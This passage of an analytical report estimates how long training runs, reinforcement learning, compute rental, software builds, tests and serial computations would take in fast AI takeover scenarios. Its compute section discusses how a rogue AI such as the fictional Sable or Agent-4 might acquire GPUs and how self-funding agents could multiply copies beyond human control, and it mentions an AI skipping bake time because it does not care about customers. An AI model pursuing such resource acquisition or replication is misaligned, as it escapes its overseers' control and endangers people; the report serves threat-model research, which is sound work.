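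The curve is fairly flat near its peak. By the same formula, a six-month run gets 94% of the useful computation of an 8.6-month run ending on the same day, and a three-month run gets 67%. A developer can give up a third of the useful computation and release the model more than five months sooner. Competition gives companies a strong incentive to release early, so this tradeoff may be one reason run lengths stopped near 90 days.

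Faster algorithmic progress shortens the longest training run worth doing. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would be under six months. If an AI doing its own research doubled their efficiency every month, the best length would be about six weeks, because methods several times better would be available halfway through a 150-day run.

Developers can reduce this trade-off by changing a run after it starts. Epoch AI notes that they can add new chips partway through, and they can sometimes adopt a better algorithm too. Runs can also exceed the ceiling. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained for 296 days, about a month beyond it.

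### Training runs in 2026

AI companies now reveal little about how long their largest runs take. Epoch AI's table has no frontier language model after Grok 3, so estimates for 2026 have to start from the number of operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a rare figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10²⁶ operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

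The figure covers all stages of training, according to a clarification from Anthropic relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post points out that the figure applies only to "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more. Even so, it means that many leading models of 2026 took less than a third of the operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3, which came out in February 2025.

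A training run that needs fewer operations can finish sooner, but its length also depends on how many chips the company uses. Performing 10²⁶ operations takes 58 days on 50,000 chips and 29 days on 100,000. A company may prefer to use fewer chips for the main run and keep the rest for research or paying customers. The statement therefore lowers the plausible length of a frontier run but doesn't determine it.

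Better algorithms also affect who could carry out a training run. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If the number of operations needed to reach a given ability keeps falling, a group with a fixed number of chips can train an equally capable model in less time each year. A scenario that uses training times from 2024 may therefore overestimate the delay.

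### Reinforcement learning and long tasks

Developers train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training updates the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. An attempt, or rollout, can be as short as one answer to a maths problem or as long as a whole software project.

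Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without a new pretraining run. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o had an overall capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital gives a similar example from Anthropic, in which three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same pretraining results scored 130, 133 and 140.

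The duration formula can be badly wrong for this stage, because each update must wait for attempts to finish. If an attempt takes 40 minutes, about the time OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra on a typical OSWorld 2.0 task, then 1,000 updates in sequence take at least about 28 days. A developer with more chips can run more attempts at once, but can't make any of them finish sooner.

Nesov observes in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that slow attempts push up the batch size. Chips that would otherwise sit idle during the wait can work on other attempts. Each update then uses more evidence, so the run may need fewer updates. But larger batches bring diminishing returns here too, since another thousand attempts at the same task add little once it is clear which behaviour worked.

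Faster text generation can help more than extra chips. Suppose that in a 40-minute attempt the model generates text for 35 minutes and waits for other software for five. If the model generates text ten times faster, the attempt takes 8.5 minutes and the 1,000 updates take about six days, more than half of which is still waiting. If a task includes a week's wait for a customer's reply, faster generation would save almost nothing, and 100 updates in sequence would take nearly two years.

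Developers can avoid such extreme cases by replacing the customer with a simulation that answers at once, rewarding progress partway through a task, or starting an update before the slowest attempts have finished. But a model trained with a simulation may learn what works on simulated customers and not on real ones. This matters for takeover scenarios, where an AI might need practice at long negotiations or at running a company, and people may respond in ways that no simulation includes.

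Even a small model can take hours to train. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) describes experiments with a model of 107 million parameters. On the same eight Nvidia H200 chips, one pass through the pretraining data took about 1.5 hours, while one pass of reinforcement learning took about five hours. The two passes used different data, so the ratio doesn't carry over to other models, but reinforcement learning was not a quick final step here.

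### Whether retraining slows rapid self-improvement

Some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. If each improvement required a new training run of several months, the runs might limit how fast the software improves. Tom Davidson examined this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note.

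Davidson measures progress in software doublings, each of which halves the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. His central estimate is that software must double about five times before the pace of progress itself doubles, although the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. This estimate ignores retraining. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the length of the training run. They can do this by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation, instead of a better model with the same computation.

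On this analysis, retraining does not stop progress from accelerating, but makes the acceleration take only about 20% longer. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate extremely fast. If one doubling were otherwise enough to double the pace, retraining would mean two were needed, so acceleration would take twice as long.

The argument assumes that a run with half the operations takes half the time. That is reasonable if the saving comes from needing less data, because the run then has fewer updates. It is less certain if the saving comes from training a smaller model on just as much text. The number of updates then stays the same, but each requires less computation, so the same chips may spend more of their time exchanging data. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow progress much more if developers cannot parallelize training enough.

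Davidson also built a deliberately simple simulation, which gives a larger delay. It begins just after a 100-day training run of 10²⁹ operations has produced an AI that can do all AI research. At that point, training algorithms double in efficiency every month, about ten times faster than in 2025. In one version, every improvement takes effect immediately. In the other, half the chips search for better algorithms while the other half continuously retrain the AI.

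Retraining has little effect at first because the 100 days of earlier training make up most of the total. After 60 days, each new operation is worth four of the original ones, but the AI's total effective training is only 1.6 times its original level. It reaches 2.5 times after 100 days and 13 times after 200. (These numbers are from Davidson's table, but his text gives 100 times for day 200.) The table below shows how long the explosion takes under different assumptions. The explosion ends when simulated capabilities reach infinity, although real progress would reach some other limit first.

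| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | Retraining, 30-day first run | Retraining, 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | Not given | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the central case, with three doublings, retraining lengthens the explosion from 5 months to 16. Across the table, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long when the first run lasts 100 days and about twice as long when that run lasts 30 days.

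The 20% and the threefold delay differ because the two methods make different assumptions about training runs before the explosion. In the simple analysis, developers shorten their runs gradually as software progress speeds up, so by the time progress is ten times faster, the runs are already short and retraining adds little delay. In the toy model, runs still take 100 days when AI suddenly takes over the research. Retraining should therefore cause a longer delay if AI's research ability jumps suddenly than if the transition is gradual. Part of the threefold delay also comes from having fewer chips. The version with retraining has only half as many for research, so it would be slower even if new parameters arrived instantly.

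The length of runs just before automation is thus an important unknown. Davidson's starting point assumed 10²⁹ operations, a thousand times more than most of the 2026 Claude models used, so the evidence from that year favours shorter runs more than his starting point did. But a company that suddenly had a much better algorithm might keep its runs long and train a stronger model, as xAI did with its extra chips.

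Many improvements need no retraining from scratch. Davidson lists better prompts, better use of tools, programs that let a model work through a task in many steps, and more efficient inference (running the finished model), for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits. A developer can apply these almost as soon as they work. More efficient inference also lets the same chips run more copies of the AI. Davidson tentatively includes fine-tuning, which belongs near this group because it takes days instead of months, as in the 2.9-day example. His toy model leaves out all these gains. If they are large, an explosion could take much less than the ten months he otherwise considers close to the minimum with 100-day runs.

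New training runs also need suitable data. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson argues that suitable data will become harder to get once AI passes the best human researchers. Developers can now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work, but nobody can demonstrate work beyond every expert's ability. The AI would have to produce its own examples by thinking for a long time, which uses scarce chips. It would also have to learn its own new techniques without the millions of articles and programs that people have written about the old ones.

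Davidson thinks retraining might make every step of progress take, say, 50% longer without preventing acceleration. If four successive improvements would have taken 8, 4, 2 and 1 months, they would now take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5. If each improvement instead required an additional one-month training run that could not be shortened, the steps would take 9, 5, 3 and 2 months, and no later step could take less than one month. Davidson's argument that retraining will not stop the acceleration therefore depends on training runs continuing to get shorter.

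## How long it takes to obtain computing power

A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 58 days on 50,000 chips, not counting the time needed to obtain them. Obtaining chips can take less than a minute or more than a year, depending on who controls them, how many the job needs and how busy the market is. The story of Sable omits how long the AI takes to obtain its 2,000 GPUs. A customer with enough money could probably have rented that many within a few weeks in December 2026, but the same order in April might have taken until the autumn.

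An AI can obtain computing power (compute for short) in four ways. It can use chips it already controls, rent others by the hour, sign a contract for a cluster (a group of servers with fast links between them) or wait for a new data centre. The ranges below are rough estimates for a customer who can pay. The estimates for large clusters are based on the start dates that suppliers were offering, and the others are less certain.

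| Source of compute | Wait in April 2026 | Wait in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the AI already controls | Seconds to a few days | Seconds to a few days |
| Rental by the hour | Sold out, with no date for new stock | Minutes with an approved account, up to two weeks for a new customer |
| Contracted cluster | 2 to 5 months or more | 2 to 6 weeks for up to a few thousand GPUs, 2 to 4 months for tens of thousands |
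| New data centre | 1 to 3 years | 1 to 3 years |

The first row applies to an AI like Agent-4, which already runs its developer's research. It doesn't need to buy computing power, but developers seldom leave many chips idle, so a large new job usually has to displace another. In December, for example, SpaceX was trying to rent outside chips to run its Grok models so it could use all the unrented capacity of its own Colossus 2 data centre for training.

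Chips that a company owns may also be unsuitable for the job. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX ran into slow connections and mismatched chips when it tried to link its Colossus 1 data centre to its others. It rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, so Anthropic got a whole data centre without waiting for anyone to build one.

Building a data centre is a physical step, but a digital plan may need chips that somebody else is still installing, in which case it cannot proceed until that work is finished. A whole project typically takes one to three years, although xAI fitted out the first part of Colossus 1 in about four months in 2024 by using an empty factory.

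### What a customer waits for

Customers renting chips may have to wait for available chips, a higher quota, identity and credit checks, a contract and machine set-up. Suppliers publish little about how long each step takes.

In a shortage, the longest wait is usually for chips to become available, partly because of how suppliers set prices. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that suppliers of hourly rentals normally fix a price and change it only occasionally. When demand rises, the chips therefore run out before the price goes up, and customers willing to pay more have to wait.

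Cloud companies set a quota on how many GPUs one account can use. The quota for new customers is often small or zero, and raising it can take anywhere from minutes to several days. Identity and credit checks take longer for bigger orders, because a supplier risks much more on a customer who promises to pay for three years than on one who pays by the hour.

A new American rule gives suppliers another reason to check their customers. Since 19 November 2026, data centres have needed a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, certain other countries or Macau, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026), the US agency that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop customers from getting around limits on chip exports by using data centres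 in third countries. A supplier therefore has to know who ultimately owns a large customer, and finding out could take weeks if the company has a complicated structure.

Contracts take time because the two sides have many terms to settle. SemiAnalysis reports that most rentals last at least six months, and that large suppliers prefer one to three years, or ideally five. During the shortage, they could demand longer terms and larger advance payments, and choose start dates that suited their stock. In the biggest deals, the AI company also helps choose the cluster's storage, networking and other parts. Once the contract begins, one server may be ready within hours, but thousands of linked GPUs may need days or weeks of testing.

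Some of these waits overlap. If a cluster becomes free in two months and the checks take two weeks, the checks can start about six weeks late without delaying access. If the cluster is already idle, the checks and the contract determine how long the buyer waits. A fast AI could compare offers and prepare its own side of the paperwork in minutes, but the supplier's staff would still have to do theirs.

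### The rental market in 2026

In April 2026, SemiAnalysis found that customers had taken all the hourly capacity for every type of GPU and were not giving it up. When the firm looked for 64 H100s or H200s, both older chips, half the suppliers it asked had nothing available. Buyers had booked all the new capacity due to come online until August or September, four to five months away. Some customers who had rented whole clusters were subletting parts of them.

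The price of an H100 on a one-year contract also rose, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. But price can be a very poor guide to how long a buyer will wait. In the figures published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the average H100 rental price stayed nearly flat, at $2.82 an hour in January, $2.83 in February and $2.80 in March. Over the same months, short-term H100 rentals went from available to sold out.

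In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess supply of chips. Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* followed in early December. In *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, Faisal (2026) reports a broker's claim that a well-known startup had begun reselling compute even though its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. Spare chips like these are already installed and running, so a new customer could start using them soon after agreeing on a price.

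Rental start dates are better evidence of the wait than prices, and they also improved. For most of 2026, rentals of under three years were almost unavailable because AI companies and the largest cloud companies had reserved almost all new chips on five-year contracts. *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, used SemiAnalysis data to report that by December buyers could order 20,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for use from February 2027. The wait for a large cluster had therefore fallen from four or five months to about two.

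More computing capacity was becoming available from several sources. Nvidia and its partners were bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX was building up to three gigawatts. The export rule had also freed about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting, enough for about 144,000 GB300s at SemiAnalysis's ratio of about 24,000 per 50 megawatts. The rule gave suppliers more to check, but it also shortened the queue for customers it did not exclude.

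Prices from these weeks are harder to reconcile. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10% in November, their first monthly fall. Ornn, which tracks completed rentals, found that the B200's price had fallen 8.8% from its peak on 8 November, to $9.07 an hour, according to a Cailian Press report reposted by SpaceX资讯 (2026) as *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Yet in the week to 28 November, the B200's price rose by 4.7% to $9.52 while the B300's fell by 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200's price may just have fallen and then partly recovered.

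Rental prices in late November were below their autumn peaks but probably still well above those at the start of the year. After a 16% drop, an H200 still cost $6.53 an hour, nearly three times the contract price of an H100 in March. The two chips and the two kinds of rental differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap that large.

SemiAnalysis attributes the November fall to new supply and a return to normal trading, and denies that demand has weakened. The startups' reselling suggests that it has, since they rented more than they could use. Demand may have weakened among some customers but not others. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said rentals of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk has an interest in saying so,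 because SpaceX rents out large clusters. But SpaceX was also looking for GB300s itself, and would consider only chips that were already switched on. Since it already had three gigawatts on the way, this suggests that large amounts of ready capacity were not easy to find.

Nobody yet knows whether the easier market will last. The shortage of early 2026 developed within a few months, after most observers had expected rental prices to keep falling. A scenario set in 2027 or later should therefore allow for both an easy market, where a modest order takes days or weeks to fill, and a shortage, where it takes several months.

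### A few machines or a whole cluster

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The 900-billion-parameter model in the earlier training example would fill about 900 gigabytes of memory if each parameter took one byte. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so one server with eight H200s could hold the model and answer many requests at once. At $6.53 per GPU-hour, the server would cost about $1,250 a day, while training the model on 50,000 H200s for 58 days would cost about $450 million.

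Computing power for running copies of a model is also easier to buy in pieces than computing power for training. Separate copies can run on separate servers, in different cities and from different suppliers. If each copy needs eight GPUs, Sable could use its 2,000 GPUs as 250 unconnected servers. The chips in an ordinary training run have to exchange data at every update, so they need to be close together and connected by very fast links. A thousand small rentals therefore cannot easily replace one large cluster with the same number of chips.

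Single GPUs are a separate market. In mid-November, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* listed 98 kinds of chip for rent by the hour on two marketplaces. Several kinds with at least 80 gigabytes of memory had between 2 and 15 offers each. That is enough to run a small model the same day, but far too few to train a large one.

Fine-tuning falls in between. The earlier example used 1,000 chips for 2.9 days, which is well within the range where prices were falling in November. Even when suppliers have spare chips, a customer might spend longer arranging the rental than using it, particularly if the suppliers want a contract of several months.

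For a large training run, the buyer has to choose between starting now with fewer chips and waiting for more. If 50,000 chips become available in 60 days and the run takes 58 days on them, it would finish after 118 days. Starting at once with half as many chips would finish at about the same time. With only 20,000 chips, starting at once would take 145 days, so waiting would be better.

A buyer who started with 20,000 chips and added the other 50,000 on day 60 would finish even sooner, on about day 84. This works only if the two groups of chips can train one model together, which is not a safe assumption given SpaceX's difficulties with Colossus 1.

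A real offer from November fits this example. SpaceX was offering a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, which Anthropic had decided not to keep renting, for delivery in early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour. Depending on the delivery date, a new tenant would wait between about one and four months before starting the 58-day run, so the wait might be longer than the run itself.

### Whether AI agents could acquire compute at scale

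All of these estimates assume that the customer has money and that suppliers are willing to serve it. An AI acting without its developer's permission might have neither money nor willing suppliers. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an early analysis of this problem, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. It considers AI agents that operate outside human control and use their earnings to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to agents doing this on a large scale.

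That conclusion can be true even if such agents never obtain 5% of the world's GPUs or as many as a large company has. The rest of the world could probably shut them out of most of the supply, and their position would get worse if the makers and sellers of newer chips were more careful about who received them. Even a large number of agents would not by itself amount to a takeover, since they might be no more capable than people and have far fewer resources than the governments and companies opposing them.

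The market and the rules have both changed since 2024. The export rule targets foreign companies, not AI agents, but a supplier that has to find out who owns each large customer will also question a customer with no owner more closely. When ordinary companies cannot find 64 GPUs, suppliers can choose their customers, and an unknown buyer is likely to be near the back of the queue.

The form of payment could affect the growth of such a population as much as the number of available chips. Suppose an agent runs on one rented server and earns twice what the server costs. If it rents by the hour, each day's surplus pays for a day on a second server, and the population could double daily as long as there were servers to rent and profitable work to do. But SemiAnalysis bases its contract prices on the customer paying 25% in advance. On a one-year contract that is three months' rent, so the agent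 would have to save for about 91 days to add a second server. In a shortage like that of early 2026, when hourly rentals had sold out, a contract might be the only option.

Whether METR's conclusion matters for a fast takeover therefore depends on how the AI would use the chips. An AI could obtain enough compute to run some copies of an existing model in minutes or weeks. Getting enough to train a better model would probably take months, and the AI would need hundreds of millions of dollars and a supplier willing to rent it a large part of a data centre. An AI that already controls its developer's chips avoids this wait, so the first row of the table is the most important for scenarios like *AI 2027*.

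## How long building, testing and long computations take

An AI with enough computers can write a program in minutes, but it still has to run the program to see whether it works. In software companies, that wait used to be short compared with the wait for people. *Going faster with continuous delivery*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, describes an early measurement in which a change to Amazon's software took an average of 16 days to reach customers. Programmers wrote the code in about a day and a half, and computers built and installed it in less than an hour. For almost 14 days, the change waited for somebody to start a build, run the tests or install the new version. Writing the code a hundred times faster would have shortened the 16 days by less than a tenth.

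The study that reported the measurement recommended automating every step after the code is written, and an AI working on its own software would probably have those steps automated from the start. It would still have to wait for programs to compile, tests to finish and slow faults to appear.

### Build times

Before most large programs can run, a computer has to compile them, which means translating the programmer's text into instructions for the processor. Small programs compile in seconds. According to the Android Open Source Project, a full build of Android, Google's operating system for phones, takes about six hours on a machine with six processor cores, each of which works on one task at a time. The project reports that the build takes about 40 minutes on the 72-core machines that Google uses, which is about nine times as fast with twelve times as many cores.

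The gain from extra cores shrinks as their number grows. Gagneraud (2022), in *AOSP build time vs CPU core count (up to 56)*, timed builds of an older version of Android on a 28-core machine. The build took 4 hours 15 minutes with four tasks running at once, 2 hours 20 minutes with eight and 1 hour 25 minutes with 16. The fastest build with any number of tasks took 55 minutes. These times roughly fit a fixed 25 minutes plus 920 minutes divided by the number of tasks. If that formula held for larger machines, the build would take at least 25 minutes however many cores were used.

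Programmers rarely need a full build. After a small change, the computer recompiles only the affected parts, which takes a few minutes for Android. Saved results from earlier builds also help. FOSDEM's *Why are Android builds so slow?* (2026), a set of conference slides, reports two hours for a full build of Android 16 on 32 virtual cores, 47 minutes with saved results on the same machine, and 30 minutes with a store shared over a network. The 47 minutes is a best case, because the saved results included everything the build requested.

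Many projects compile and test each change automatically. Programmers often consider ten minutes an acceptable wait, but only 16% of these automated builds are that quick, according to research cited in *The Promise and Reality of Continuous Integration Caching* (2026). Huang, da Costa and colleagues examined 269,930 automated builds from 107 machine-learning projects in *Characterizing and Predicting the Longest CI Builds in Machine Learning Projects* (2026). The longest 18% took at least 39 minutes each and accounted for 80% of the total build time. About 39% of these long builds failed, so programmers often waited more than half an hour to learn that something needed fixing.

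### Fifty rounds of fixing and testing

After a failed test, the programmer changes the code and tests it again. Suppose a project needs 50 such rounds, each with two hours of thinking and 20 minutes of testing. At human speed, the project takes about 117 hours. At s = 100, each round's thinking takes 1.2 minutes, but the project still takes about 18 hours, nearly 17 of them spent on testing.

| Project | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 100 |
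|---|---|---|---|
| 50 rounds, 20-minute tests | 117 hours | 27 hours | 18 hours |
| 50 rounds, 10-minute tests | 108 hours | 18 hours | 9 hours |
| 25 rounds, 20-minute tests | 58 hours | 13 hours | 9 hours |

Halving the length of the tests saves a human team only 7% of its time, which may not be worth the effort, but at s = 100 it saves almost half the time.

A fast AI should also do more thinking before each test than a person would. At s = 100, doubling its thinking would add only 1.2 minutes to each round, and would save time overall if it removed three of the 50 rounds. A human team that doubled its thinking would have to remove 24 rounds to finish sooner.

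Measurements of how much time today's coding agents spend waiting vary widely. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the agents Claude Code and Codex for their own work. Tools, such as commands that compile or test a program, took about 60% of the agents' response time, and generating text took about 40%. Calls of more than a minute made up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of the tool time, while the median request needed only 0.3 seconds of tool time. Some of the tool time was not spent waiting for a machine, because it includes questions to the user and jobs that one agent hands to another.

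Other measurements come from test problems. *JS²* (2026) reports that generation took 99.87% of the time on MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that the model accounted for 71–98% of the running time on several benchmarks. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that the model accounted for 40–45% of the time on coding tasks that took 5 to 11 minutes, partly because starting the agent and its software environment took another 31–48%. The last column below shows how much faster the work would be if generation took no time and nothing else changed.

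| Measurement | Share of time spent on generation | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| *JS²*, short exercises | 99.87% | About 770 times |
| *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*, benchmarks | 71–98% | 3.4 to 50 times |
| *AgentCgroup*, coding tasks | 40–45% | 1.7 to 1.8 times |
| Zhu and colleagues, daily work | About 40% | 1.7 times |

Program size probably explains much of the difference. An exercise of a few lines runs in a moment, while a real project has to compile and pass its tests. The daily sessions are the better guide to a takeover scenario, because most of the software there would be large.

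### Tests that can share the work and tests that take a set time

Running 1,200 independent one-second tests takes 20 minutes on one machine and about one minute on 20 machines. Using 20 machines would cut the 50-round project at s = 100 from 18 hours to less than two. But a test of an installed program can't start until another job has built and installed it. Huang and colleagues found that the longest builds were more common in projects with longer chains of dependent jobs.

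Extra machines can also find rare faults sooner. A fault that occurs at random, on average once in 1,000 hours of running, has a 95% chance of appearing within about 3,000 hours on one machine, or within three hours on 1,000 machines. But extra machines don't reveal a fault sooner if it builds up gradually. If a program fails to release 10 megabytes of memory each hour and has a gigabyte to spare, every copy will take about 100 hours to crash.

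A good tester can sometimes avoid the full wait. Measuring memory use would reveal this fault within about an hour, and sending the program ten times as many requests might make it crash in ten hours. These shortcuts work best for faults the tester already suspects. To catch the others, companies release new versions in stages and watch what happens. Engineers call this wait bake time.

Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* quotes Amazon's description of these waits. A typical release waits at least an hour after each single-machine stage, at least 12 hours after the first group of regions, and two to four hours after each later group. It may also have to wait for a certain number of customer requests, such as 100, so that the new code gets enough use. The whole process can take four or five business days. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation*, guidance for Amazon's cloud customers,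 lists releasing changes in quick succession without such waits, called bake time, as a mistake.

An AI would not have to wait these four or five days. Bake time mostly protects customers, and an AI that didn't care about them could install a new version everywhere at once. It would have more reason to wait if a fault could disable the servers it was running on. Four or five days is therefore a reasonable estimate for a cautious AI, but it shouldn't be included in the minimum time a plan would take.

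### Fewer experiments through better judgement

An AI that can't shorten a test may still need fewer tests. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this ability on eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model being evaluated chooses the experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments one at a time on a single H100. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of wall-clock time, whichever comes first. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

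Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as those best attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of GPU time to match a result that took an expert 40 hours. Only one experiment runs at a time, so the higher efficiency reduces waiting time as well as hardware use. A larger cluster would not have the same effect, because it allows more experiments in each round but not more rounds of learning from the results.

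One way to avoid running an experiment is to predict its result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the attempts. Recent models have closed about half the gap between simply guessing that each experiment will score the same as the one before and the best accuracy that random variation between repeated runs allows. Extra thinking may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, although the confidence interval includes no improvement.

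The best models' efficiency at learning from experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025. In the fastest period of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of progress in a week. To do that on a fixed number of chips, it would need to learn about 52 times as much from each hour of experiments as human researchers do. Going from the current 2.3 times to 52 times would take four and a half more doublings, or about 14 months at the current pace, with a range of 8 to 23 months because the doubling time is uncertain.

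That extrapolation favors the scenario, because TasteVal's tasks need only one GPU and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The quality of the models' final results is also improving much more slowly than their efficiency, doubling every 14.6 months relative to the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submissions, and it found none with a component new to the research literature.

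Needing fewer experiments would matter a great deal to an AI developer, because experiments use far more computing power than the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how three companies divided their research compute spending.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs |
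|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, computer-generated training data, unreleased models and other research. These are shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the computing operations, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than a final training run does.

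They are also not shares of calendar time. If a developer did everything on one cluster and a 58-day final run took 10% of the cluster's time, the other work would take another 522 days. Large companies avoid this delay by running experiments on other chips at the same time. An AI with a single rented cluster couldn't do that, but it could skip many experiments if it already knew what had worked for others.

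Denain and Wu looked for this effect in MiniMax and Z.ai, which are behind the leading companies and can learn from them. As expected, MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question. An AI that had been running its developer's research, like Agent-4, would have an even better starting point because it would also know the results of the developer's unpublished experiments.

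### Computations that machines cannot share

In some computations, each step needs the result of the one before, so extra machines do not speed them up. The updates in a training run are partly like this. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes an almost entirely sequential computation designed to lock a message until a certain amount of time has passed.

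They first considered encrypting the message with a short key, so that a computer would need a known time to try every possible key. But a thousand computers could split the keys among them and finish a thousand times sooner. Their solution uses a large number n, the product of two secret primes. The solver starts with a smaller number, squares it, divides by n and keeps the remainder, then repeats this with the remainder, t times in all. If n is 77 and the starting number is 2, the sequence begins 2, 4, 16, 25, 9. For example, 16 squared is 256, which leaves 25 after division by 77.

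If the starting number is a, the answer is the remainder when a^(2^t) is divided by n. Whoever set the puzzle knows the two primes, p and q, and can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which gives the answer in a few thousand multiplications. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for a solver without the primes. Using many computers then doesn't speed up the solution, although Rivest and colleagues pointed out that using a faster computer does.

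In 1999, Rivest set a puzzle of this kind, called LCS35, to mark the 35th anniversary of a computer science laboratory at MIT. It required about 80 trillion squarings, and he meant it to last about 35 years. In his 2019 talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest explained that he chose the number by estimating that a computer could do 3,000 squarings a second in 1999, and assuming that computers would become 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that. On a 1999 computer, the puzzle would have taken about 845 years.

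Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the LCS35 puzzle on 15 April 2019. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, says his computation took three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* gives three and a half years. A group called Cryptophage solved the puzzle again on 10 May, after two months of computation. The speeds below are the number of squarings divided by the length of each run.

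| Solver | Squarings per second | Time for 80 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate for a 1999 computer | 3,000 | 845 years |
| Fabrot, on an ordinary PC | About 780,000 | 3 years 3 months |
| Cryptophage, on a specialised chip | About 15 million | 2 months |

Both solvers still had to do every squaring in order, but each squaring had become much quicker. Fabrot's program was about 260 times as fast as the 1999 estimate, whereas Rivest's assumptions allowed for only about a 20-fold improvement by then. Part of the difference comes from software, because Rivest's estimate was for a Java program and Fabrot used a library designed for arithmetic with very large numbers. Cryptophage gained another factor of 20 by combining a new squaring algorithm with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured for a particular job. Finding the two primes would have made the squarings unnecessary,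 but even the factoring records that AI agents helped to set in 2026 involve much smaller numbers.

A serial computation therefore has a firm minimum length only for a given machine and method. Faster thinking could not have sped up Fabrot's run once it had started, but it might have produced Cryptophage's algorithm years earlier. Cryptophage started its computation about three years after Fabrot and finished only 25 days after him. Someone facing a 39-month computation has good reason to look for a better method while it runs, since a method that takes two months would still finish first if it were ready within three years.

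## Network distance, data transfer and limits set by online services

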